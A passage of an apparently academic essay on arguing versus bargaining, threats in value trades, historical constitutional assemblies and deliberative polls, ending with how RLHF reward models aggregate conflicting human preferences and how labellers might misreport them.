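Such deals become much harder when both sides always want more resources and each wants to use them in its own very specific way. Similar views may not help. In the essay's example, two people agree that worship matters a great deal but worship different gods. Each has less to offer the other than either could offer someone who cares mostly about the environment.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent AI systems could find trades people would miss and draw up contracts nobody could break. Such a contract would help Victoria make sure Paul keeps his promise, but it couldn't establish what he would have eaten without it.

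### Why threats could cancel the gains

A person who knows what someone else cares about can use that knowledge to trade with her or to threaten her. In the Forethought essay's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can commit to mistreating large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. After an ordinary trade, neither side has reason to think this about the other. Gauthier used much the same comparison to rule out gains from coercion.

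Carrying out threats could do great harm even if it used few resources. Suppose that, on Bob's view, a unit of resources used to cause suffering does 100 times as much harm as the same unit could do good. If people spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats and used the other 99 per cent well, he would count 99 units of good against 100 of harm, and would think it better if none of the resources had been used.

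In Nash's theory nobody has to carry out a threat, but Alice may misjudge how much Bob is willing to give up, and then the animals suffer. Even if Bob always gives in, he loses resources that he would have used well, and people with good values may be less willing to make threats in return.

Lying about one's plans can also turn a trade into something close to a threat. Suppose Rebecca never intended to donate to the gun lobby but told Christopher that she would unless he gave up his own donation. If he agreed, she would gain a concession from him without giving up anything herself.

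Laws against threats would help, but people who expect to gain from making threats have a reason to oppose such laws. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that a system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They say they have not studied the problem in much depth, and that people are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats could make threats more likely. Their essay shows that people with different values could gain enormously from trade, but whether they would depends on the risk of threats, which the essay doesn't estimate.

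Trade can also fail if only a few people hold power, because many moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. A majority might also ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. The timing of the bargain matters too. People who mostly want a comfortable life can get nearly all of it today with few resources, which leaves plenty for others. Once they are very rich, they may want more galaxies, and their wants will be much harder to satisfy.

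### Whether self-interest belongs in the argument

Follett and the other reader could agree about the window only because each said what they wanted for themselves. An older tradition kept talk of self-interest out of deliberation. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, Mansbridge finds this view in the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, in Hannah Arendt and in Habermas's first major book, published in German in 1962. Habermas described eighteenth-century public debate as a search for what reason required in everyone's interest, and thought it decayed once organised interests began to haggle in public. Arendt said that a voter who forces his representatives to serve his private interests is like a blackmailer.

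Mansbridge thinks this tradition makes it harder to reach fair decisions. If nobody may mention his own interests, others can't question him about them, and he is less likely to find out that he has misunderstood them. A decision made in the name of the common good may then ignore the people who lose by it. She also argues that decisions last longer when people understand their interests well enough to keep supporting what they decided.

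The American political theorists Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers take a middle position in their chapter of *Deepening Democracy* (2003), edited by Archon Fung and Erik Olin Wright. They let people state their interests as information about what a policy would do, but argue that a policy's benefit to one person does not justify it to anyone else. In the same volume, Mansbridge argues for a larger role for self-interest. In their 2010 paper, Mansbridge and colleagues accept self-interest on the conditions that fairness constrains it and nobody uses coercion, though they acknowledge that no real discussion is completely free of coercion.

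The example of the couple with the job offers supports the larger role well. "Boston would be better for me" seems to be a good reason between partners, and it would be odd to insist on an argument about the common good. Cohen and Rogers could reply that it counts only because both partners already accept that each one's career matters equally. On that account, the justification comes from the shared principle, and the partners use the remark about Boston to work out how to apply it.

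That reply seems right. If self-interest counts only when fairness constrains it, then fairness explains why the other person should accept the result. A farmer who says that he wants the water gives the fishers no reason to give way unless he can also say why it would be fair for him to have it.

Mansbridge's advice to let people state their self-interest is still the better advice. When a meeting accepts only public-spirited reasons, people learn to present their private interests as public ones, as when a demand for full irrigation is described as "the interest of the valley". Self-interest is easier to question when it is stated openly. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest* reports a similar warning from Mansbridge and Christopher Karpowitz against focusing too heavily on common interests.

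However, openness is risky for the weaker party. Fishers who can't afford to wait have good reason not to admit it until they know the farmers won't use it against them. A council that wants them to speak freely could first get both groups to agree that urgent need will count in a claimant's favour.

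## What happens in real assemblies and negotiations

Arguing and bargaining are easier to tell apart in theory than at a real meeting, where people can do both in one sentence. A farmer might tell the fishers, "We need water in May because the seedlings die without it, and if we get it we'll mend your weir." If the fishers agree, a listener may not know whether the reason or the offer convinced them.

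Researchers have looked for the difference between consensus and compromise in the records of constitutional assemblies, diplomatic conferences and a dispute over a waste incinerator. Others have set up their own negotiations and discussions, where they could control what each participant knew.

### Philadelphia and Paris

The Federal Convention wrote the US Constitution behind closed doors in Philadelphia in 1787, while the Assemblée Constituante wrote the first French constitution in public between 1789 and 1791. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, treats the two as opposite extremes.

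James Madison, a Virginia delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, later defended its secrecy. He said members would have felt bound to stick to positions they had taken in public, but in private each was "open to the force of argument". Elster thinks secrecy also let delegates bargain more openly, which Madison didn't mention, because they had less need to present their proposals as good for everyone. Madison's notes include both fine reasoning and hard bargaining.

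Elster finds neither rational consensus nor negotiated compromise in the French records. Every speaker appealed to the public interest, but many spoke and voted against their convictions because they were afraid. The radicals insisted on voting by roll call, which let people circulate the names of the radicals' opponents in Paris. Elster believes this fear did much to defeat the proposals for an upper house and an absolute royal veto.

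The clearest threats in Philadelphia came in the dispute over the Senate. Small states wanted an equal vote for every state, and large states wanted votes in proportion to population. On 30 June Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". He added that he did not mean to intimidate anyone. On 5 July Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered that the country had to be united. He said, "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will," and went on to mention the gallows.

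Both sides later rephrased their threats as warnings. Elster uses "threat" for a statement of what the speaker himself would do, and "warning" for a prediction of something outside his control. Bargainers find warnings useful because a prediction sounds like a contribution to the argument. In the Polish talks of 1989, the government's negotiators were careful not to threaten the opposition movement Solidarity with a Soviet invasion. They said only that the Soviets would probably intervene if reform went too far, and that neither side wanted that. A warning can also make the predicted event more likely. When the Comte de Mirabeau said in the French assembly that the king's troops might forget they were soldiers, he may have encouraged them to do so.

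The Philadelphia delegates argued about how to treat states that did not yet exist. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts wanted to limit the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman of Connecticut appealed to family interest, replying that the delegates' grandchildren might live in the west. A few days earlier, George Mason of Virginia had argued on principle that the delegates should not sacrifice "what we know to be right in itself" for fear that it might favour future states, and that those states must come in as equals.

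Elster takes Mason's argument as a genuine appeal to fairness, and he reports that arguments of this kind won. The future states had no delegates and could not threaten anyone, so bargaining power doesn't explain why these arguments succeeded. But Mason's motives may have been mixed, since he had long belonged to the Ohio Company, which speculated in western land.

The comparison cannot show how much of the difference between the assemblies came from secrecy. According to *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*, the Federal Convention had 55 members and the French assembly about 1,200. Morris, who was in Paris at the time, complained that the French spent half their time "hollowing and bawling". The French assembly also sat between royal troops and Parisian crowds. Elster admits that he treats the setting as the cause of the differences when it is only part of the explanation.

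Elster recommends that committees meet in private and the full assembly in public. He thinks the Spanish constitution-makers of 1978 may have come closest to the right balance between the two. They also had several large issues to trade, including the role of the Church and the autonomy of the provinces. Czechoslovakia's politicians could not make such trades in 1992, because no other issue mattered enough to trade against the future of the federation. Elster also recommends holding the assembly away from big cities and soldiers, and giving it a deadline so that nobody can gain by stalling.

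### Why selfish speakers appeal to fairness

Suppose that everyone at a meeting cares only about his own side. It is not obvious why anyone would bother with impartial arguments when he could bargain or call for a vote. In his essay on the strategic use of argument, Elster gives five reasons:

- A speaker who seems to stand on principle looks unwilling to compromise, so others may give way. This appeals most to people with little else to bargain with.
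- Talk of the public good can hide a private deal, because it makes the deal's real effects harder for outsiders to discover.
- Some listeners have nothing at stake, and an impartial reason may win them over.
- People may disapprove of anyone who openly demands things for himself, especially in public.
- A majority that offers a fair-sounding reason lets the minority save face. A humiliated minority might do damage rather than give in.

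All five depend on at least a few people really caring about fairness, because nobody would gain by pretending to care if everyone knew that no one did.

To keep up the pretence, a selfish speaker also has to ask for less than he wants. If the rich propose a tax cut for all of the rich and no one else, listeners will distrust any principle they offer for it, however impartial it sounds. The rich would do better to support a smaller cut that also helps some poorer people. Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy. In the valley, farmers who say that water should go to whoever owns the most land will convince nobody. They will sound fairer if they say it should go to whoever would lose most without it, but in some years that rule will send the water to the fishers.

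Hypocrisy doesn't always have this effect. In the 1920s, Yale wanted to admit fewer Jewish students but did not want to announce a quota, because one had just caused a scandal at Harvard. It instead adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York. At various times, American politicians used literacy tests in the same way to keep Black people and Catholics from voting. In both cases, an impartial rule made discrimination easier to defend. A speaker's stated principle restrains him only if his listeners can see its practical effects and can hold him to it when it no longer suits him.

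Elster also warns against assuming that every impartial argument disguises self-interest. After communism fell in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his advisers drafted the law for the first free elections. Under a majority system, their movement, Civic Forum, would have won nearly every seat. Havel liked that system for other reasons, but he and his advisers chose proportional representation because they wanted every political tendency in the new parliament, including the Communists.

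### Diplomats who give reasons

Diplomats are instructed to serve their own countries, so it is hard for argument to influence negotiations between states. For that reason, Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004) set out to study seven such negotiations in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, including talks on child labour, land mines, nuclear weapons, climate change and the International Criminal Court.

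The researchers first wanted to know which phases of the talks consisted of arguing and which of bargaining. They soon gave up this plan because nearly everyone did both all the time. Diplomats justified their demands by citing treaties or accepted facts. So the researchers asked instead when arguments changed the result.

The researchers compared what each government said before, during and after the talks. They counted it as a sign of persuasion if a government began to justify its position in a new way or conceded a point that no outside event had forced on it, or if the result went against the wishes of the strongest parties. They applied Habermas's criterion by inferring a reasoned consensus if the governments gave the same reasons for accepting a treaty, and a compromise if the reasons differed.

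In several of the cases, more powerful actors moved towards arguments that weaker ones had made. Ulbert and colleagues attribute this to the structure of argument. Bargainers need to consider only each other's power and wishes, but people who argue have to appeal to something both sides accept, such as an earlier treaty or a scientific finding, and the weaker side can appeal to it too. At a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a diplomat from a nuclear-armed state lost his case when he seemed to question the treaty's duty to disarm. Even a negotiator who begins with purely strategic aims has to show that he is open to good arguments, because others stop listening to someone who only repeats himself. He may then find it hard to ignore an argument that goes against him. Risse calls this "argumentative entrapment".

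New facts helped most when they changed what the dispute seemed to be about. The International Labour Organization had treated child labour as a result of poverty, which implied that poor countries could do little about it until they grew richer. Its staff then showed that child labour also prolongs poverty, so even poor countries had a reason to act at once. Governments had defended land mines as militarily useful until a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross found that their military use was modest and that they did great harm to the societies where armies laid them. In both cases, negotiators could then strike bargains that had not been possible before.

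The study also casts doubt on the idea that people argue about rules and bargain about shares. Diplomats mostly bargained when dividing something up, but they first had to agree on what would count as a fair division, and they could not settle that by trading. The climate talks stalled for years because governments never reached a reasoned agreement on fairness. People who have begun to bargain may therefore have to go back to arguing.

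The results on secrecy were mixed. Private meetings worked best when negotiators had fixed instructions and needed to think aloud about ways around them, while public meetings worked best when speakers needed the audience's consent but did not know what it wanted. In the talks on the criminal court, arguments had more influence in front of an interested public than in private.

The evidence for persuasion is weaker than these examples suggest. The researchers had written records for only four of their cases, and many of the diplomats they interviewed couldn't remember who had argued what. They dropped one case for lack of data, and money ran out before they could finish others. They also inferred persuasion by ruling out other explanations, so they would have mistaken any motive they overlooked for persuasion. And the strongest states did not always change their positions. The United States,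 Russia and China stayed out of the land-mine treaty, and the United States voted against the statute of the criminal court. Arguments in those talks may have united the weaker states more than they persuaded the strong ones.

### An incinerator in Neuss

In the early 1990s, the German county of Neuss brought in a mediator to help settle a dispute over its waste plans, mainly about where to build an incinerator. The mediation ended without a consensus. The political scientist Katharina Holzinger analysed what people had said there in *Bargaining Through Arguing* (2004).

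Holzinger classified each utterance by what the speaker was doing with it, such as asserting, justifying, demanding or promising. For example, "burning plastic releases dioxins" is an assertion, and "we won't accept a plant near the school" is a demand. She found that people bargained by arguing, rather than doing mainly one or the other, as one would expect if the two were separate ways of dealing with a conflict. This makes sense, because a resident who doesn't want the plant near the school has to say why before the county can work out what might satisfy her. Her reason may be the dioxin claim, which can be true and still be part of her bargaining position.

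In *Context or Conflict Types*, Holzinger (2005) compared the mediation with a debate in the German parliament on embryonic stem cells. Both the type of conflict and the institution were important in determining whether people argued or bargained. A county can offer residents better filters or a different site, but it is harder to see what someone could offer a member of parliament who believes an embryo has a right to life.

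Holzinger's study and the diplomatic one both undermine the idea that a meeting is either a discourse or a bargain. They leave intact the distinction between giving a reason and making a threat, which coders need to classify what speakers say. But counting the reasons doesn't show how much they affected the outcome, as Ulbert and colleagues also conclude about their own material.

### Knowing which side you are on

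Bargainers who appeal to fairness may be sincere and still disagree, because each side's idea of fairness tends to suit that side. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed experiments on this tendency in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997).

They and their colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a Texas court case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement. They bargained over small sums of real money, and both lost money if they delayed. If they failed to agree, a judge's decision set the payment. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for coming close, and wrote down the settlement they thought a neutral person would call fair.

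In the most revealing version, some pairs learned their roles before reading the papers and others only afterwards:

| When the students learned their roles | Gap between the two sides' guesses at the award | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the case | About $18,600 | 28% |
| After reading the case | About $6,900 | 6% |

Everyone read the same papers, so private information can't explain the gap. Bargainers' incentive to misreport what they want can't explain it either, because the students wrote their guesses in private and earned more by being accurate. Those who knew their role seem to have read the evidence in their own side's favor, and they then mistook reasonable offers for unfair ones.

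Telling students about the bias did not remove it. But when the researchers asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case, the share of failed talks fell from 35 to 4 per cent. The stakes were a few dollars and the students had no history with each other, so these percentages probably don't apply to a real lawsuit. The bias does seem to occur outside the laboratory, though. When the researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to name comparable districts, the unions named better-paid ones than the boards did. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed most, but a bad relationship could have caused both the difference and the strikes.

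Farmers can't forget that they are farmers, so the valley can't copy the experiment with the roles. But each group could write down the other side's best points before anyone names a figure.

### What discussion does to preferences

The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the *deliberative poll* to find out what ordinary people would think if they had time and good information. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together, often for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with a moderator and ask experts questions. Nobody asks them to reach an agreement. At the end, they answer the same survey again in private.

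Polls of this kind test Dryzek and Niemeyer's hope that discussion can give people a common view of the options even if they still disagree about which is best. In the valley's vote on weirs, discussion led everyone to see the options as a line from no weirs to all of them, and the cycle of majorities disappeared. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this effect in real deliberative polls.

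The measure is the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single arrangement of the options along a line. In the valley, the score was two thirds before the discussion, because the farmers' ranking did not fit, and 1 afterwards. With three options, the score cannot fall below two thirds, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the people, and putting that option in the middle makes everyone else's ranking fit. A score of 0.7 on three options therefore shows very little shared structure.

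Scores rose after deliberation, especially on issues that people had thought little about beforehand and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. People did not in general agree more about which option was best, so the increase wasn't just a by-product of growing consensus. This is good evidence that discussion can make majority votes more coherent, but it gives less support to the hope that discussion will reveal a shared interest.

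Comparing opinions before and after the event cannot separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing papers. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar and colleagues, 2010) reports a poll around New Haven, Connecticut, that was designed to address this problem. A random half of the participants discussed an airport expansion first while the other half discussed how towns should share tax revenue, and then the groups swapped topics. Discussion had only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, a prominent local issue, and a much larger one on opinions about revenue sharing, which had attracted little attention. If that pattern is general, the farmers and fishers will learn most from discussing issues they have not yet argued about.

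People in such groups might also change their minds because others pressure them. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin et al., 2022) examined 21 deliberative polls to see whether members of a group became more alike, whether groups moved towards extremes, and whether opinions shifted towards those of the better-off and better educated. It found no strong or regular tendency towards any of these. The result is reassuring about well-moderated groups of strangers with nothing at stake, but council members might behave differently if they owed money to someone with an interest in the decision.

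Some effects of deliberation last. In 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters, and the organisers questioned a control group at the same times. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups still differed a year later in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. The researchers attribute this difference to greater engagement with politics, which is not the same as a lasting change of mind about the issues discussed.

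### Conviction, pressure and tactics

On the night of 4 August 1789, the French assembly voted unanimously to abolish feudalism. *The night of August 4, 1789* (Elster, 2007) treats the episode as a study in how people influence one another. Peasants had been attacking country houses for weeks. Some nobles were probably moved by the ideal of equality and some by fear, and others may have hoped to save part of their property by giving up the rest. Spite also played a part. Historians tell how the bishop of Chartres proposed to end the nobles' hunting rights, and the Duc du Châtelet responded by proposing to end the Church's tithe. The record of the vote does not show which motive each man had.

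Researchers can narrow down why someone changed position. A change of opinion in a private questionnaire is more likely to reflect conviction, because there is no audience and no concession to gain in return, although people may still write what they think the organisers want. A new position that someone keeps after the other side has lost its power to reward or punish them is stronger evidence of conviction. Researchers can rarely gather either kind of evidence from diplomats and constitution-makers.

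Even a refusal to compromise can be hard to interpret. In late August 1789, three radical leaders offered a deal to Jean-Joseph Mounier, a moderate who wanted both an upper house and an absolute veto for the king. They would support both if he accepted a weaker upper house, gave up the king's right to dissolve the assembly, and agreed to regular conventions to revise the constitution. Mounier refused. He later wrote that it would have been wrong to make concessions on a matter of principle, but according to later historians, he thought he already had the votes. He didn't, and the assembly rejected both proposals.

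## Learning one objective from people who disagree

Engineers who train AI systems on human judgements, like historians of 1789, have a record of what people chose but seldom of why. In value learning, they infer what a system should pursue from people's choices, judgements or feedback. Chatbot developers commonly use a form of this called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, which gives answers the scores that best explain those choices, and adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce high-scoring answers.

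Suppose the valley council trains an assistant in this way to answer questions about the river. Residents will often pick different answers. One may have misread the question, another may not know what sheep dip does, and a third may want the water for his own fields. It makes sense to average out misreadings, correct errors of fact, and look for a fair settlement when interests conflict. But the reward model gives each answer only one score, so anyone who uses it has to assume something about why people disagree.

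### One utility and some noise

The usual assumption comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers *a* and *b* have utilities *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), the chance that a person picks *a* is

P(*a* over *b*) = exp *u*(*a*) / (exp *u*(*a*) + exp *u*(*b*)).

When two answers are equally good, people pick each one half the time. If one answer is better by 1, they pick it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is better by 3, 95 per cent. This is a reasonable model of one person who is more likely to pick the worse answer when the two are close in quality.

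Pooling many people's choices can hide disagreement among them. If 80 out of 100 choices favour *a* over *b*, the formula estimates that the utility of *a* is higher by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20. The estimate is the same whether 100 people share a mild preference for *a* and each has a one in five chance of choosing *b* by mistake, or 80 farmers would always choose *a* and 20 fishers would always choose *b*. The reward model treats the 20 choices of *b* as noise around a utility that everyone shares, even when they are the only evidence of what the fishers want.

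In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing or what instructions they followed. They prove that pooled scores rank answers in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same pattern for every answer. Slips of attention may well meet these conditions, but conflicts of interest don't, because a fisher who dislikes one pro-irrigation answer will probably dislike the next one too.

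### A vote that nobody held

Now suppose 100 residents compare three answers to the question of who should get the August water. Answer A says the fields, B says the fields in early August and the channel in late August, and C says the channel. Fifty-one people rank them A, B, C, and forty-nine rank them B, C, A. In a *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place:

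| Answer | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fields first | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B: split the month | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C: channel first | 0 | 49 | 49 |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to either of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers in exactly this order, provided there is plenty of data and every pair comes up equally often. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so an answer with more total wins gets a higher score, whichever answers it beat. Here the fit puts B about 0.7 ahead of A, which implies that 67 people in 100 would choose B over A, when in fact 49 would.

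B looks like a compromise and may be a fair one, but nobody negotiated it. The engineers could also change the winner by changing which answers they include, even if every resident's preferences stayed the same. Without C, A would win by 51 to 49, even though all 100 residents think C is worse than B.

Residents who understand the rule can also change the result. If the 51 pretend to like B least and rank the answers A, C, B, the totals become 102 for A, 98 for B and 100 for C, so A wins. But if the 49 also misreport their preferences and rank the answers C, B, A, C wins with 149 points. The 49 prefer C to A, but the assistant now recommends an answer that everyone likes less than B. The labellers have been bargaining through their rankings without being able to make each other offers.

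Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage this can do. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, and they show that two recent methods for people with diverse preferences are not. In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can make the result of one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad. The labeller claims to care intensely about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, and the system gives up things that do matter to supply it.

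Ruling out manipulation altogether can greatly reduce the average payoff. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average payoff, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. Roughly, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may want the opposite of what the others want, and both options may be bad for everyone.

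Their partial remedy is to estimate each labeller's tastes separately and use the median. Suppose five people give the length of an answer weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last person claims 100 instead, the average jumps from 3 to 22, but the median is still 3. The method also uses cautious estimates, and with enough comparisons from each labeller, it leaves them only a small incentive to lie. Its result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, although with more labellers, each must supply more comparisons. The proof assumes that the system can vary every relevant feature of its behaviour independently, which is a strong assumption when a resource is scarce, since an answer that allocates more water to the fields usually allocates less to the channel.

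### How strongly people care

Even if everyone is honest, their rankings leave out how much they care. Suppose we could measure the residents' utilities on a common scale from 0 to 10. Both rows below fit the same rankings:

| | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| The 51 value A at 10 and B at 9; the 49 value A at 0 and B at 10 | 5.10 | 9.49 |
| The 51 value A at 10 and B at 1; the 49 value A at 8 and B at 10 | 9.02 | 5.41 |

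B is much better on average in the first row and much worse in the second. An engineer who sees only which answers people rank higher can't tell which row is true. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method is guaranteed to order the options by average utility, however many comparisons it uses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme that helps poorer students pay for college. The reward model therefore learns to favour answers that leave it out. This saves most pupils a moment's reading, but it may keep the others from going to college. Giving more weight to strong feelings would fix this case, but the researchers warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has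 the most extreme preferences.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost when a system's designers have only people's comparisons and don't know their utilities. Their measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility the system could achieve if the designers knew everyone's utilities to the average utility it achieves from comparisons alone. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and 2 means that people may get only half of what was possible.

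They assume that each person chooses by her own Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities between 0 and 1 and the gap between them multiplied by a number *β*. The higher *β* is, the more reliably she picks what she prefers. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*).

At *β* = 1 this is 1.08, and at *β* = 5 it is 2.53. Reliable choosers are harder to serve because their choices reveal less about how much they care. People who make mistakes make fewer of them when they like one option much more than the other. Someone who always picks what she likes better chooses the same way whether she likes it slightly better or far better.

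When *β* is large, standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about *β*, which is twice this limit. In practice, engineers keep the trained chatbot close to the original model, and with that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the limit with or without the restriction. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote.

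Nash learning is named after Nash's equilibrium, not his bargaining solution. Nobody in it has a fallback or can refuse the result. In the August water example, it would choose A, which beats both other answers by 51 to 49. A is the right choice if the second row of utilities is true and the wrong one if the first is. Nash learning's advantage over RLHF is in the worst case, so it can still do worse than RLHF on a particular question.

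### Treating the disagreement as real

Another approach keeps the disagreement in the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range shows that some hidden factor is making people choose differently. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the estimated range, the best version of their method put the harmful answer first for 13 per cent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent.

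The improvement came from caution, since the same model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32 per cent, when the researchers ranked answers by the middle of the range. Caution suits harmful answers because one serious objection may be enough reason to withhold one. It would be less useful for the August water, where every answer has serious objectors. The raters in this experiment disagreed because they had different instructions, which is much easier to fix than a conflict of interest.

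Engineers can also estimate a separate reward for each labeller or group and choose whatever is best for the one that does worst. MaxMin-RLHF is a method of this kind. With the utilities in the table above, it would choose B in the first row, where the worse-off group gets 9, and A in the second, where the worse-off group gets 8. Both choices also have the higher average. But the rule would also take 5 from everyone else to give the worst-off group another 0.1. It needs a common scale to identify the worst-off group, and it gives every group a reason to exaggerate how badly off it is. MaxMin-RLHF is the second of the two methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues show to be open to manipulation.

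Sometimes people don't need to share an answer. Companies whose users have accounts know something about each user and can give them different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. It keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixtures for the groups she belongs to. After each comparison, it shifts weight towards the mixtures that did better.

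With enough data, the method matches the best possible worst-case distortion for every named group at once. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the system can give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but a very small group requires much more data.

Brodkey and colleagues tried the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The learner saw one simulated choice per person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how well each group did. In a second test, a language model played sixteen kinds of person and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table gives the average distortion for the group that did worst:

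| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Different mixtures for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one mixture for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The new method without the groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Coffee served at random was better for the worst-served group than coffee chosen by either method that ignored the groups. Both methods raised the average across the population but left several groups worse off. The researchers call these studies exploratory, and they picked the groups after looking at a reserved part of the data. The coffee result is more convincing than the other study's result because real people supplied the ratings.

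Coffee is also the ideal case because one person's cup takes nothing from anyone else, whereas the reservoir has only one sluice for everyone. An assistant trained this way might tell farmers that the fields should get water first and tell fishers that the channel should. Both groups would rate its answers highly, but they would still have to settle who gets the water.

### Weights that someone has to choose

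When people must share one outcome, a system that serves all of them needs some way to combine their utilities. Harsanyi, the economist behind the common prior assumption, proved the best-known result about this in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then, apart from a constant, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

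*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each member's expected utility, and it must average the group's as well. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities does this for every pair of lotteries.

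The theorem doesn't specify the weights. Suppose a system divides 100 units of water to maximise the weighted sum in the reservoir case where the fishers' payoff is the square root of their share. If the fishers' weight is *r* times the farmers', the fishers get (*r*/2)² units, up to 100. With equal weights they get a quarter of a unit. At *r* = 10 they get 25 units, and at *r* = 20 they get all the water. To give them the 33.3 units they get under Nash's product, *r* must be about 11.5.

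So choosing the weights is the same as choosing the split, and the farmers and fishers will argue over *r* as they argued over the water. Even equal weights require someone to decide how many units of the farmers' payoff are worth one unit of the fishers'. Harsanyi favoured equal weights because an impartial observer would imagine having the same chance of being anyone in the group, but that observer still has to compare the farmers' payoffs with the fishers'. In ordinary reward learning, engineers set weights without meaning to, since a labeller who makes a thousand comparisons has far more influence than one who makes ten.

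### When beliefs differ too

In Harsanyi's theorem, everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser dropped that assumption in 1979 and considered rules that combine people's beliefs into one set of probabilities and, separately, their utilities into one utility function. They proved that such a rule can always respect unanimous preferences and unanimous beliefs only if it makes one person a dictator over values. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Mongin reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and utilities separately. If members' beliefs and utilities differ enough, a group that ranks its options by expected utility can follow their unanimous preferences only by adopting one member's ranking, and under a stricter unanimity condition even that fails.

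Suppose the farmers put the chance of a dry August at 0.8 and the fishers put it at 0.2. A Pareto-efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of the two groups' expected payoffs, each calculated from that group's own probabilities. With equal weights, the farmers' payoff in a dry August counts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the fishers' for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of four to one. In a wet August the ratio is one to four. A single set of probabilities and a single utility function would require the same ratio in both cases, which is possible only if the farmers and fishers agree on the probabilities or one group has no weight.

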